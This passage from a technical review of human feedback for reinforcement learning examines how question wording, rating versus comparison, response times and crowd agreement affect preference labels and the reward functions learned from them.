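| Training, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Every intervention moved answers towards partial return, by 10 percentage points when only the wording changed and by 22 to 27 otherwise. The interventions were less effective for regret. Displaying it helped a great deal, training helped somewhat on the original task but not on the new one, and changing the wording made no clear difference. One reason is that untrained raters already leaned towards regret, which left less room for improvement.

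Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect fatigue in the spaceship experiment. Raters who had learned regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, rating the difficulty 2.4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2.

Sessions with training took about twice as long as those without, roughly 30 minutes against 15 judging by the pay rates. Trained raters were less often unable to decide. Raters answered "can't tell" on 27 of 500 pairs in the control group, 9 in the regret group and 3 in the partial-return group.

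These experiments were small, and the people who remained in the groups may not have been comparable. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group for failing comprehension or attention checks, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the wording experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. The significance tests treated each comparison as a separate observation, even though all the answers in a group came from nine or ten people, so the p-values are probably too small. The training groups also answered a new question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so their results combine the effects of training and wording.

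In another follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group of ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that raters would take the actual outcome into account, including luck. The question did not significantly shift answers that way, but it did shift them significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

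### Disagreement without carelessness

In the training experiment, the control group's answers matched a synthetic labeller that compares partial return on 53.7% of comparisons and one that compares regret on 68.8%. Both figures come from the same answers, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the choice of labeller. A low match rate with a labeller that compares returns may therefore mean that raters are looking ahead. The 500 pairs in this experiment came mostly from random moves, which suggests that regret's advantage is not confined to pairs that researchers pick to distinguish the two measures.

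The same difference can arise between two raters. For the pair in which both segments have a partial return of −2, a rater who thinks the question is about points so far should answer "same", while one who thinks it is about good driving should choose the segment that approaches the goal. Both have watched carefully, and each would repeat their answer if shown the pair again.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half the raters judge by partial return and half by regret, that nobody makes mistakes, and that the two accounts favour different segments on 30% of pairs. Two randomly chosen raters use the same account half the time, and then they always agree. Otherwise they agree on 70% of pairs. Overall agreement is therefore 85%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.70 if left and right are equally common. Removing careless raters would not raise either figure, since nobody in the example is careless,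 but a clearer question might.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not measure this effect directly. Apart from an attention check, no two raters in the same group judged the same pair. Their results show that the wording of a question can change the answers, so a report of rater agreement should include the exact question and any training. They also suggest that the 2017 instruction to judge only the visible behaviour may not have been enough on its own, since about a quarter of answers in the delivery task didn't match partial return even after practice with feedback.

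Raters may also differ in what they expect of the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that people's beliefs about the agent's abilities affect their preferences. Regret is calculated as if the agent acts perfectly after the segment ends, but a rater who expects clumsy driving could reasonably penalise a van for passing close to a sheep, even if that is the shortest route.

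### Does steering change what is measured?

Researchers collect comparisons to find out what people want, but if they first teach people a formula for answering, the answers may reflect the formula instead. Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, and that researchers should establish what the answers measure before combining them. On that view, a displayed score or a leading question is another cue that could shape people's preferences.

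Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into an answer, not the values themselves. A rater who knows what bricks and sheep cost can use those costs to judge either immediate outcomes or decision-making. The researchers also considered whether their interventions had simply taught people the costs better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted both accounts best, but in each of the three main experiments, the answers that best fitted each account came from the group steered towards it. They also regard comparisons as similar to survey answers, which always depend partly on the interface, so leaving the question vague doesn't make it neutral.

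The reply is convincing for the delivery task, where the researchers had taught everyone the same rewards and could check the answers against them. It is harder to apply when raters use their own standards, as in the 2017 backflip experiment, which had no written reward function. In such cases, nobody can easily verify that training hasn't changed people's values.

Raters scored how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained on partial return averaged 4.2, and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. People trained on partial return were therefore sometimes giving answers they didn't endorse. These answers can still be useful if the algorithm treats them as statements about points so far, but they are not direct evidence of which behaviour the person would rather see.

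Closer conformity did not always produce a better reward function. Training on partial return raised the match rate by 22 points, but the reward functions learned from those answers often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of pairs in which one segment ended early, which had also caused trouble in the 2022 study. Performance improved when they added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels.

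## Timing comparisons against ratings of single clips

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question that raters answer about a pair of clips. Researchers can also show a single clip and ask how good it is. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the same people compare pairs of clips and rate single clips, and counted their answers.

### Half an hour with each method

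The 20 participants were not experts and knew nothing about the simulated robots beforehand. Seven worked with Cheetah, which was meant to run to the right as fast as possible, and seven with Swimmer. The other six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 30 minutes rating single clips, in random order, with a ten-minute break between them. Clips lasted one to two seconds in both halves, and there were only two possible ratings, such as "good" and "bad". Participants first watched examples of desired and undesired behaviour and could ask for a trial run.

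The raters averaged 8.7 comparisons a minute (one every 6.9 seconds) and 14.03 ratings a minute (one every 4.3 seconds), so a comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. At these rates, a rater would make roughly 260 comparisons or 420 ratings in half an hour.

These comparisons took longer than the 3 to 5 seconds in the 2017 study, although the clips were about as long. White and colleagues counted answers over the whole half-hour, so their averages include any pauses or time spent waiting for new clips, which could account for some or all of the difference.

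Participants gave more ratings than comparisons for every robot, but the gap was widest for Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar. This is plausible, but they report average counts for each robot rather than times for individual pairs, so they haven't tested it.

After each half, participants filled in a questionnaire about effort, success and frustration, and at the end they compared the two methods directly. They found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. Even so, they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

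### Time per clip watched

Each comparison covers two clips, so participants spent about 3.4 seconds per clip when comparing, about a fifth less than the 4.3 seconds they spent when rating. Comparisons were slower per clip only in Cheetah, where they took more than twice as long as ratings.

The difference in time per label matters when researchers test the two methods with synthetic labellers and give each the same number of labels. Kharyal and colleagues did this in their simulated experiments, and pointed out that a person would have to assess twice as many trajectories to supply the comparisons. Going by the 2024 timings, though, the comparisons would take only about 1.6 times as long as the ratings.

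How much of the extra time raters spent watching depends on whether the two clips in a pair played side by side or one after the other. If each clip lasts 1.5 seconds and nobody replays it, a rating leaves 2.8 seconds for everything other than watching. A comparison leaves 5.4 seconds if the clips play side by side and 3.9 seconds if they play one after the other. Either way, the second clip seems to add more than its own running time, presumably because the rater has to weigh it against the first.

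### What each answer tells the learner

White and colleagues argue that a comparison conveys only one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is, or whether either clip is any good. If both clips show failures, the rater can at best call them equal.

A rating with two classes, like a comparison, conveys at most one bit, and only if both classes are equally common. If 90% of clips are bad, a rating conveys at most 0.47 bits, so 14 ratings a minute convey at most 6.6 bits, compared with a maximum of 8.7 bits a minute for comparisons. By this count, ratings lose their speed advantage once the rarer class makes up less than about 15% of the clips. That could easily happen early in training, when the agent does almost everything badly. Comparisons also fall short of their maximum, because answers to near-identical pairs are close to random. White and colleagues acknowledge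 that unbalanced classes can harm learning from ratings.

The formula they use to link ratings to rewards shows how similar the two tasks are. They rescale the predicted returns of all rated segments to run from 0 to 1, and place a boundary B between the classes. With two classes, their formula simplifies to

probability of "good" = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (R − B)))

where R is the segment's rescaled return and k reflects how consistent the rater is. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second segment. A two-class rating is thus a comparison between the clip and a standard that the rater carries in memory. The program sets B so that the number of segments above it equals the number that the rater called good.

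Ratings made to a shared standard can be used to order clips that nobody has compared directly. If seven clips are rated "good" and seven "bad", the ratings imply an order for 49 pairs, but these orderings rest on only 14 judgements and don't cover pairs within the same class. The standard can also shift during a session, so a clip that looks good after five minutes may look poor after 25, when the agent has improved or the rater is tired. White and colleagues describe consistency as an open problem, and suggest using ratings for fast early progress and comparisons for later refinement.

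Each answer on a finer scale gives more information. One of the authors rated Cheetah clips with two to eight classes, in three runs for each number of classes, and the agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The user study used two classes, which was one of the weaker settings for learning but may have favoured speed, since choosing between two classes is presumably quicker than choosing among five.

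With equal human time, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or somewhat better. The exception was an agent trained on one Cheetah participant's ratings, which ended with a reward below −10, while the other runs all ended above zero and usually above 20. Ratings gave clearly better results for the three best participants, but this is weak evidence because White and colleagues picked them after the fact. A further test is also weak evidence because one author supplied all the answers. Both methods produced backflips with Hopper, and White and colleagues thought the best one learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

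### Longer clips in a 2026 rating study

Kharyal and colleagues' eight participants rated fixed sets of clips instead of following an agent as it learned. Seven rated a set of 159 clips of the Reacher arm, and six rated a set of 115 clips of Hopper, this time with the goal of hopping forward. The study took about an hour, including consent forms, instructions, practice and questionnaires. Someone who rated both sets in that hour can't have averaged more than about 13 seconds per clip, but the study gives no more precise measure of speed.

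Participants could replay clips, skip them and choose how many classes to use. They used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper, and some classes contained a single clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Each person had a different scale, so unlike a judgment of "left is better", a rating of 4 doesn't mean the same thing from every participant.

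Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a standard questionnaire, where 1 is low and 7 is high. They were less positive about their own success, which they scored at 4.86. The first three participants didn't receive the questionnaire, so these figures come from at most five people. Nobody in the study compared pairs of clips, so the low workload doesn't show that rating clips is easier than comparing them.

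The instructions help explain why the Hopper clips were longer. Participants learned to rank an immediate fall lowest, then a brief attempt to stand, then a single hop, and several hops in a row highest. A 50-step clip may be too short to distinguish one hop from several. Kharyal and colleagues set the limit at 200 steps because much longer clips make it harder to learn a reward function. Reacher clips stayed at 50 steps because a complete run on that task lasts at most 50 steps.

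A Hopper run also stops when the robot falls, so poor behaviour often produced shorter clips. Clip length was therefore a clue to quality, which it is not when all clips are equally long.

### Labelling time and waiting time in RIME

Some reported labelling times are much shorter than those of White and colleagues. In their study of *RIME*, a method for learning from unreliable comparisons, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that Hopper should learn to do backflips. Each student gave 100 comparisons per algorithm, in batches of ten, and labelling took about five minutes.

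That is 3 seconds per comparison if the five minutes cover 100 pairs. But Cheng and colleagues trained two agents at once for each student, one with RIME and one with an older algorithm, and shuffled the two sets of pairs together. If the five minutes cover both sets, each comparison took 1.5 seconds, which is barely enough time to look at two short clips.

The students spent about 20 minutes in total, because they had to wait while the agents trained and the program prepared new clips. They produced no labels for about three-quarters of that time. For a project that pays people by the hour, this waiting could matter more than whether an answer takes two seconds or four.

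Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. Random answers would have contradicted it about half the time. Haste may have contributed, and the brief instruction may have too, since the students had to decide what counts as progress towards a backflip. Cheng and colleagues didn't record how the errors related to the time spent on each pair.

### Why similar clips take longer

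The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options, predicts that people take longer to choose between similar clips. It assumes that a person accumulates evidence until it is strong enough to settle the choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version in which the evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, with random noise added. The person chooses the left option if the evidence reaches +a first, and the right option if it reaches −a first.

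The rate v is the difference in value between the options, as the person sees it. The threshold a reflects caution, because a higher threshold requires more evidence. If the left option is better, so that v is positive, then

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × v))

The function tanh(x) is close to x for small x and levels off at 1 for large x. When v is zero, the mean decision time is a². The second formula is again the Bradley-Terry model, with d = 2av, so the drift-diffusion model keeps the usual account of choices and also predicts decision time.

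The table shows the results for a = 1, with time in arbitrary units. The last column gives the statistical information about v in a single choice, scaled so that two equal options give 1.

| Drift rate v | Mean decision time | Accuracy | Information in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 73% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.001 |

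When two clips are nearly identical, v is close to zero and only the noise pushes the evidence towards a threshold. Decisions are then slow and unreliable, although the mean decision time can't exceed a². More caution improves accuracy but makes decisions much slower. Raising a to 2 increases accuracy at v = 0.5 from 73% to 88%, but it also increases the mean decision time from 0.92 to 3.05.

The model could also explain the Cheetah result. If a rating is a comparison with a remembered standard, two clips can both be easy to rate but hard to compare. In an invented example, the standard is 0 and two poor clips have values of −2 and −1.9. Each clip is far from the standard, so rating it takes 0.48 units of decision time. The clips differ from each other by only 0.1, so comparing them takes almost 1.00, about twice as long. But two clips on either side of the standard, at −0.5 and 0.5, are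 slower to rate than to compare. Whether ratings save time should therefore depend on the mix of clips, and White and colleagues' figure of about 60% may not apply to other tasks.

Decision times can also help to distinguish hard pairs from hasty raters. A cautious rater (a = 1) judging a hard pair (v = 0.2) is right 60% of the time. So is a hasty rater (a = 0.2) judging an easier pair (v = 1), but the cautious rater takes about 25 times as long. The RIME students also matched the expert reward function about 60% of the time, and recording the time taken for each decision might have shown whether haste was part of the problem.

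The model assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate from the start. This is reasonable for two pictures that are fully visible at once, but in a video clip the decisive moment may come at the end.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

If strong preferences lead to fast answers, a fast answer is evidence of a strong preference. Researchers could then use decision times to learn how much a person prefers one clip, without asking an extra question. Based on the table, this would probably help most between v = 2 and v = 4, where the mean decision time halves but accuracy hardly changes because the rater nearly always picks the better clip. Between v = 0 and v = 0.5, accuracy rises by 23 percentage points while the mean decision time barely changes.

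In this model, the information in the choice and the decision time together equals the mean decision time. Adding the decision time to the choice therefore raises the information only from 0.79 to 0.92 at v = 0.5, but almost sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.48, at v = 2.

Li and colleagues code a choice as +1 for left and −1 for right, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. The tanh terms cancel, which leaves v / a. For v = 2 and a = 1, the average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.48, so the ratio is 2. They use these ratios from many pairs to estimate how much a person values each feature of the options.

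Li and colleagues tested a program that had a fixed total of response time in which to find a person's favourite option. Estimates based on both choices and response times led to fewer errors than estimates based on choices alone. When only choices were used, a version that deliberately asked about close pairs did worse than one that didn't. Li and colleagues point out that close pairs take longer and that the program can't identify them in advance. The second reason may matter more. Slowness alone is a poor reason to avoid close pairs, because a choice at v = 0.5 gives nearly six times as much information per unit of decision time as a choice at v = 2.

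These tests used real human response times only indirectly. Li and colleagues took three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and used the fitted models to generate new choices and times. The simulated people therefore had realistic levels of caution and preference, but they followed the model exactly. The datasets came from experiments on simple choices, not comparisons of agent behaviour.

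Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the approach to reward models built from neural networks. These models rarely see the same pair twice, so a program has to estimate the average decision time for each pair, and errors in that estimate could distort the rewards. To limit the damage, they fit the reward difference r by minimising the average of

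(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Here Y is the choice, T the measured decision time, t the estimated average time for that pair, and r₀ a rough first estimate of the reward difference. If t is too high by e, the second term adds e × r₀ and the third subtracts e × r. When r₀ is close to r, these changes nearly cancel, so a small error in t has little effect.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimate grows only polynomially. Their estimate also beat the choice-only estimate in experiments, including one on about 500,000 images generated from text. But they simulated every response time. For the images, they used an existing scoring model in place of people's preferences and generated both choices and times from the drift-diffusion model.

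Neither study deals fully with the differences between raters. For example, a cautious rater with a = 2 would take 1.00 time units on average for a strong preference of v = 2, while a hasty rater with a = 1 would take 0.92 for a weak preference of v = 0.5. If researchers pooled the two raters' answers and treated faster answers as stronger preferences, they would rank the weak preference above the strong one.

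*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times within a group, such as the answers from one rater or one session. If a rater answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method assumes that the first preference is the strongest and the third the weakest, and fits the rewards to that order. The exact times don't matter, so a single very long pause does limited harm. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

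In tests with simulated response times, where each group of answers had a different speed, the method matched the Bradley-Terry fit using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains for language models and control tasks, but there they measured preference strength by agreement between annotators and by simulated returns. None of these gains is evidence about the response times of people watching clips.

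Sorting answers by rater doesn't remove the clips' effect on answer time. If one pair differs visibly after 0.3 seconds and another only after 1.4 seconds, a rater with equally strong preferences on both would answer the second at least a second later. That is a large delay when a typical answer takes three or four seconds. When clips vary in length, like those of Hopper in the 2026 study, two successful runs would also take longer to watch than two early falls, however strong the preference.

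The extra time would do little harm if it were the same for every pair. Li and colleagues found that their method worked about as well with total response times as with decision times alone, but they assumed that the difference between the two was constant for each person. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often make this assumption for visual tasks, and that in more complex tasks the extra time may depend on the material. For clips, researchers could extend the grouping in *ResponseRank* to compare times only between pairs of similar length. Response times could still differ because the decisive moment comes earlier in some clips than in others.

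Attention is harder to control. Looking away for ten seconds makes a rater's preference appear very weak, and pressing a key without watching makes it appear very strong. Li and colleagues warn that response times from crowd workers may be unreliable for this reason, and suggest filtering them with eye tracking. That would remove much of the appeal of response times, which otherwise take no extra effort to collect.

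## Fifty raters per pair: how agreement changes as the agent learns

One person's choice between two clips doesn't show whether other people would choose the same one. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple therefore asked 50 people about every pair. Their 2024 study tracked agreement between raters over ten rounds of feedback and compared the raters' answers with a synthetic labeller's on the same clips.

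### The walker experiment

The agent was a simulated two-legged robot, which the researchers trained separately to stand, walk and run. For each task they collected answers in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart, with 200 pairs per round. Raters read a description of the task, watched two clips side by side and chose one of the four standard answers. The description of walking came from the 2017 study, and Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar ones for standing and running. As in 2017, raters had to judge only what they saw in the clips.

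The majority answer became the label. Each round, the reward model learned from 100 of the 200 pairs, and the other 100 were a reserve in case raters couldn't judge many of the pairs.

The 2,033 raters came from 46 countries. They only had to be able to read English, and they earned a set amount per pair. Each rater gave between 1 and 1,897 answers, with an average of 138, for a total of about 280,000. Metcalf and colleagues report no judging times, but at the 3.3 seconds per comparison that the 2017 Atari raters took, these answers would have taken about 260 hours, compared with between five and six hours for one rater per pair.

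The extra votes mainly cancel out random mistakes. If every rater independently picks the better clip 60% of the time, the majority of 50 raters picks it about 92% of the time. But if most raters share a misreading of the clips or a different idea of good walking, adding more raters doesn't help.

### Agreement and ties over ten rounds

Across the three tasks, Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. With the invented answer shares used earlier, those values would correspond to plain agreement of about 41% and 64%. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the rise in kappa to raters more often preferring the same clip, not to more of them agreeing on a tie.

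Before the first round, the robot had only moved at random and explored without a goal, so few clips can have looked much like standing or walking. Because the three agents were still identical, raters judged the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. Ties were about equally common in each task, and most preferences were weak.

The tasks then diverged. For standing, raters moved steadily from ties to clear preferences, and by the eighth round they agreed strongly on most pairs. For walking and running, about as many pairs had low agreement as high agreement in that round, and in the last round ties still looked about as common as preferences. Ties on these two tasks became less common at first, then more common again in the middle of training. Metcalf and colleagues contradict themselves about what happened next, describing both a steady fall until the last round and a renewed rise after step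 110,000. They show the distributions only as plots, so the exact rate of ties is not available for any round.

"Cannot tell" won the vote on 27 of the 200 pairs (13.5%) in the first round, and on no more than that in any later round.

Metcalf and colleagues measured the strength of agreement on a single pair with this score:

agreement = α × (‖x‖ / ‖u‖ − 1)

Here x lists the share of votes for each answer, u lists equal shares, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. The score should run from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, but with the printed constant, α = √2 − 1, it never reaches 1. For a unanimous vote between two answers, the bracket is √2 − 1, or 0.41, so the score is 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.17. With four answers, the maximum is 0.41. The constant that works for two answers is 1 / (√2 − 1), so the printed constant may be the reciprocal of the intended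 one.

The slip doesn't affect the ranking of pairs, because α multiplies every score equally, but it does affect how to read the published threshold. Metcalf and colleagues call a preference weak if its score is below 0.4. With the corrected constant and two answers, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a vote of about 80% to 20%, so some "weak" preferences were fairly clear majorities.

### How well agents learned from the crowd

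The match rate in the table is how often the crowd's majority answer agrees with the synthetic labeller's. The other columns give the return of agents trained on human or synthetic labels, as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Match rate, first round | Return after first round (human / synthetic) | Return after last round (human / synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
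| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The match rates are low for a majority vote of 50 people. The students in the RIME study, who answered alone, matched an expert reward function about 60% of the time. Carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement, because most random errors cancel out in a majority vote. Ties explain some of it, because the synthetic labeller never recorded one, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch.

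Since the clips were the same for all three tasks, the lower rate for running must come from the task and not from the choice of pairs. Standing and walking differ by about seven of the 173 usable pairs, which is too small a difference to interpret.

Agents could learn well even when the match rate was low. Running had the lowest match rate, yet after one round both human and synthetic labels produced agents about as good as one trained on the true reward. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on all three tasks at this stage, but the advantage was short-lived. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the returns were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.60 for standing, 0.56 and 0.54 for walking, and 0.40 and 0.42 for running.

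Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels did better at first because they included ties. When two robots flail, the synthetic labeller must pick a winner even when their returns barely differ, and the reward model then learns from a distinction that hardly matters. This explanation is consistent with *B-Pref*, where ties from a synthetic labeller helped a four-legged robot learn. But raters may also have looked ahead, as in the delivery task, and favoured a robot that seemed about to get up. A run with the human ties removed would have helped separate these explanations.

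After the last round, the agents trained on synthetic labels pulled ahead of those trained on crowd labels on every task, by far the most on standing. The crowd labels also seem not to have clearly separated walking from running. In the published example, the robot trained to walk from human labels is actually running, with both feet off the ground at once, and the one trained to run may be walking.

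### Does judging become harder or easier?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that raters find comparisons harder as the robot's behaviour approaches the target. Their main evidence is that agents trained on human labels fell behind at the end. But raters agreed most in the last rounds, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this was because the task became easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. There are several ways to reconcile the two observations.

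As training went on, raters may have found the pairs easier to judge but come to agree on a standard that differs from the reward. The best example is standing, where raters agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round. Yet over training as a whole, standing had the lowest match rate of the three tasks, and its agents ended furthest behind.

Alternatively, the average may hide a growing split between easy and hard pairs. Later in training, some pairs show a competent robot next to a clumsy one, while others show two competent robots. Suppose 60% of late pairs are easy, with 85% agreement between two random raters, and 40% are hard, with 33% agreement. Overall agreement is then 64%, well above the 41% of the first round, even though the hard pairs are harder than anything raters saw at the start. These shares are invented, but the walking and running results look like such a mixture,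 since many pairs were at both ends of the scale and ties stayed common. An agent would also need these hard pairs in order to improve further.

Raters' criteria may also change. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the annotator for a shorts-folding task first looked at whether the robot made each fold. Once the robot folded reliably, the annotator looked at wrinkles and alignment. If a crowd of raters made the same shift without being told which details matter, they could agree on the obvious failures and disagree on the rest.

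The final gap may also come from the training that followed the last labels, rather than from how hard the last comparisons were. The two sources of labels performed about equally well until raters stopped giving feedback at step 190,000. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on a reward model that received no new labels. An agent that keeps optimising a fixed reward model will drift towards behaviour that nobody has judged, and mistakes in the model that were harmless earlier can start to matter. Synthetic labels rank every pair by the true return, so a reward model trained on them may extrapolate better.

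This timing seems the biggest problem for the claim that judging gets harder, because the fall in performance isn't direct evidence about the last-round labels. The design can't show whether judging got harder, since the clips changed from round to round, and so did the reward models that helped to select them. No rater judged the same pair twice, so there are no self-consistency figures. If raters had judged a fixed set of pairs in every round, changes in the raters could have been separated from changes in the clips. Judging times would have helped to show whether the late pairs were hard, and an agent that kept receiving human labels after step 190,000 would have shown whether the gap came from stopping the labels.

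### Training on the pairs that raters agree about

Keeping only the labels on which raters agree is a common precaution. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a system for improving chatbots, did this with answers about when a chatbot should generate an image. Metcalf and colleagues tested this precaution on first-round pairs by training agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100. They measured returns on the same scale as before.

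| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement produced the worst agents on every task, so agreement is somewhat informative about a label's value. But for standing and walking, training on the pairs with the highest agreement was clearly worse than training on randomly chosen pairs. For running it was slightly better, though the difference was within one standard deviation.

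For standing and walking, the random set beat both of the others. If only label quality mattered, it should have fallen between them, because it mixes good and poor pairs. A likely reason is its variety. Raters agree most on obvious contrasts, and a reward model that sees little else may learn to recognise a fall without learning what distinguishes two decent attempts. The agreement score may also have favoured the wrong pairs, because a unanimous tie would have counted as high agreement if Metcalf and colleagues calculated the score over all four answers.

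This was a hard test for the filter. Only about 30 pairs in the first round had even moderate agreement (a kappa of around 0.5), so roughly 70 of the hundred "highest agreement" pairs had less. With only 173 usable pairs, the top and bottom hundred also overlapped by 27 pairs, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is. A filter might do better in later rounds, when raters agree on more pairs, but Metcalf and colleagues didn't test this.

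Filtering raters instead of pairs involves a similar trade-off. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which studies preference data for language models, ranks users by how attentive they seem and drops the least attentive. The best cut-off varied between groups of users but was moderate, because a lenient one leaves careless answers in the data and a strict one leaves too little data.

Another option is to keep doubtful labels but give them less influence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving each answer's term in the loss a weight that falls if the rater or the item has been inconsistent. With 50 votes per pair, an even simpler method is to use the vote shares as the label, since the loss accepts intermediate labels. Yuan and colleagues mention (0.75, 0.25) as a way to record a mild preference. The majority rule gives votes of 26 to 24 and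 50 to 0 the same label, (1, 0), and the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. With vote shares, 26 to 24 would become (0.52, 0.48), and the loss would be lowest at a reward difference of just 0.08. Metcalf and colleagues had the votes to try this but used only the majority.

### How often raters see no difference

Other studies allow rough estimates of the indifference rate. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had about 100 crowd workers compare three-second clips of simulated robots, including a two-legged walker. The workers judged which clip showed more of a particular attribute, such as speed, rather than which clip was better, and could answer "left", "equal" or "right".

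The researchers could check answers about two of the attributes, speed and torso height, against measurements from the simulator. Workers were right about speed 85.55% of the time with ties counted as wrong and 96.96% of the time with ties excluded. If the simulator never records an exact tie, dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of answers that were not ties, about 88%, so about 12% were ties. For torso height, the figures are 84.25% and 98.16%, which implies about 14% ties.

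The same calculation works for *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026). Ten participants compared clips of a real robot whose movements came either from videos of people or from remote control. They preferred the video-based version in 69.68% of comparisons, or 80.4% when ties are excluded, so about 13% were ties. Participants answered on a scale from −100 to 100, and only an answer of exactly 0 counted as a tie, which probably kept the number of ties down.

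In *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for video models that respond to commands, 40 raters chose a tie on 9.6% of questions about moving the camera and 13.4% of those about turning it. Across ten kinds of question, the more often raters chose a tie, the less often their remaining answers matched the automatic score (r = −0.76), so excluding ties doesn't remove all the difficulty.

These rates are all between about 10% and 15%, far below the nearly even split between ties and preferences that Metcalf and colleagues describe for walking and running. A single named attribute is probably easier to compare than a whole gait, but the studies also differ in how they chose pairs. Some studies can't be used to estimate how often raters are indifferent. In *PAWS* (2026), for example, ten people compared robot clips without a tie option.

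### Narrower questions

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a robot has to serve toast with a spatula. One run might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two careful raters could disagree about which run is better overall but agree about which is cleaner. When annotators named their own criteria, they used 41 labels across 295 pairs and gave about five judgements per pair. Raters who answer a single overall question have to weigh all such criteria with no agreed way to do so.

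In Dong and colleagues' data, agreement varies by attribute. No two workers judged the same pair in the main collection, so the researchers later asked three of the workers to judge the same 100 random pairs of walker clips. The table shows how often all three gave the same answer.

| Attribute | All three agree | All three agree, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
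| Left or right leg preference | 79% | 97% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% |

Agreement was lowest for humanness, meaning how closely the robot's movement resembles a person's. The written definition included instructions to mark down falls, shaking and unsteady standing, but workers had to decide for themselves what human movement looks like. Even so, three people agreed on 86% of the pairs once the researchers excluded ties. Excluding ties raised agreement by 12 to 18 percentage points for every attribute, so much of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to count rather than which clip showed more of the attribute.

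The highest agreement in these studies comes from Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *StrideWorld*, who tested video models that generate a scene and move through it on command. Ten paid research assistants judged generated videos on three questions:

- whether the camera in a single video follows the commands at a steady pace (160 videos, kappa 0.87);
- whether two routes end at the same place (140 pairs, kappa 0.83);
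- which of two videos keeps the shape of the scene more stable (40 pairs, kappa 0.86).

Each question came with detailed rules. For the routes, raters compared fixed objects such as doors and pillars in the enlarged final frames. They counted the place as the same only if the objects were off by no more than about 3% of the image width, and answered "different" if they were unsure. The rule for unsure raters raises agreement without making anyone more certain, because people who might have split between "same", "different" and "can't tell" all answer "different".

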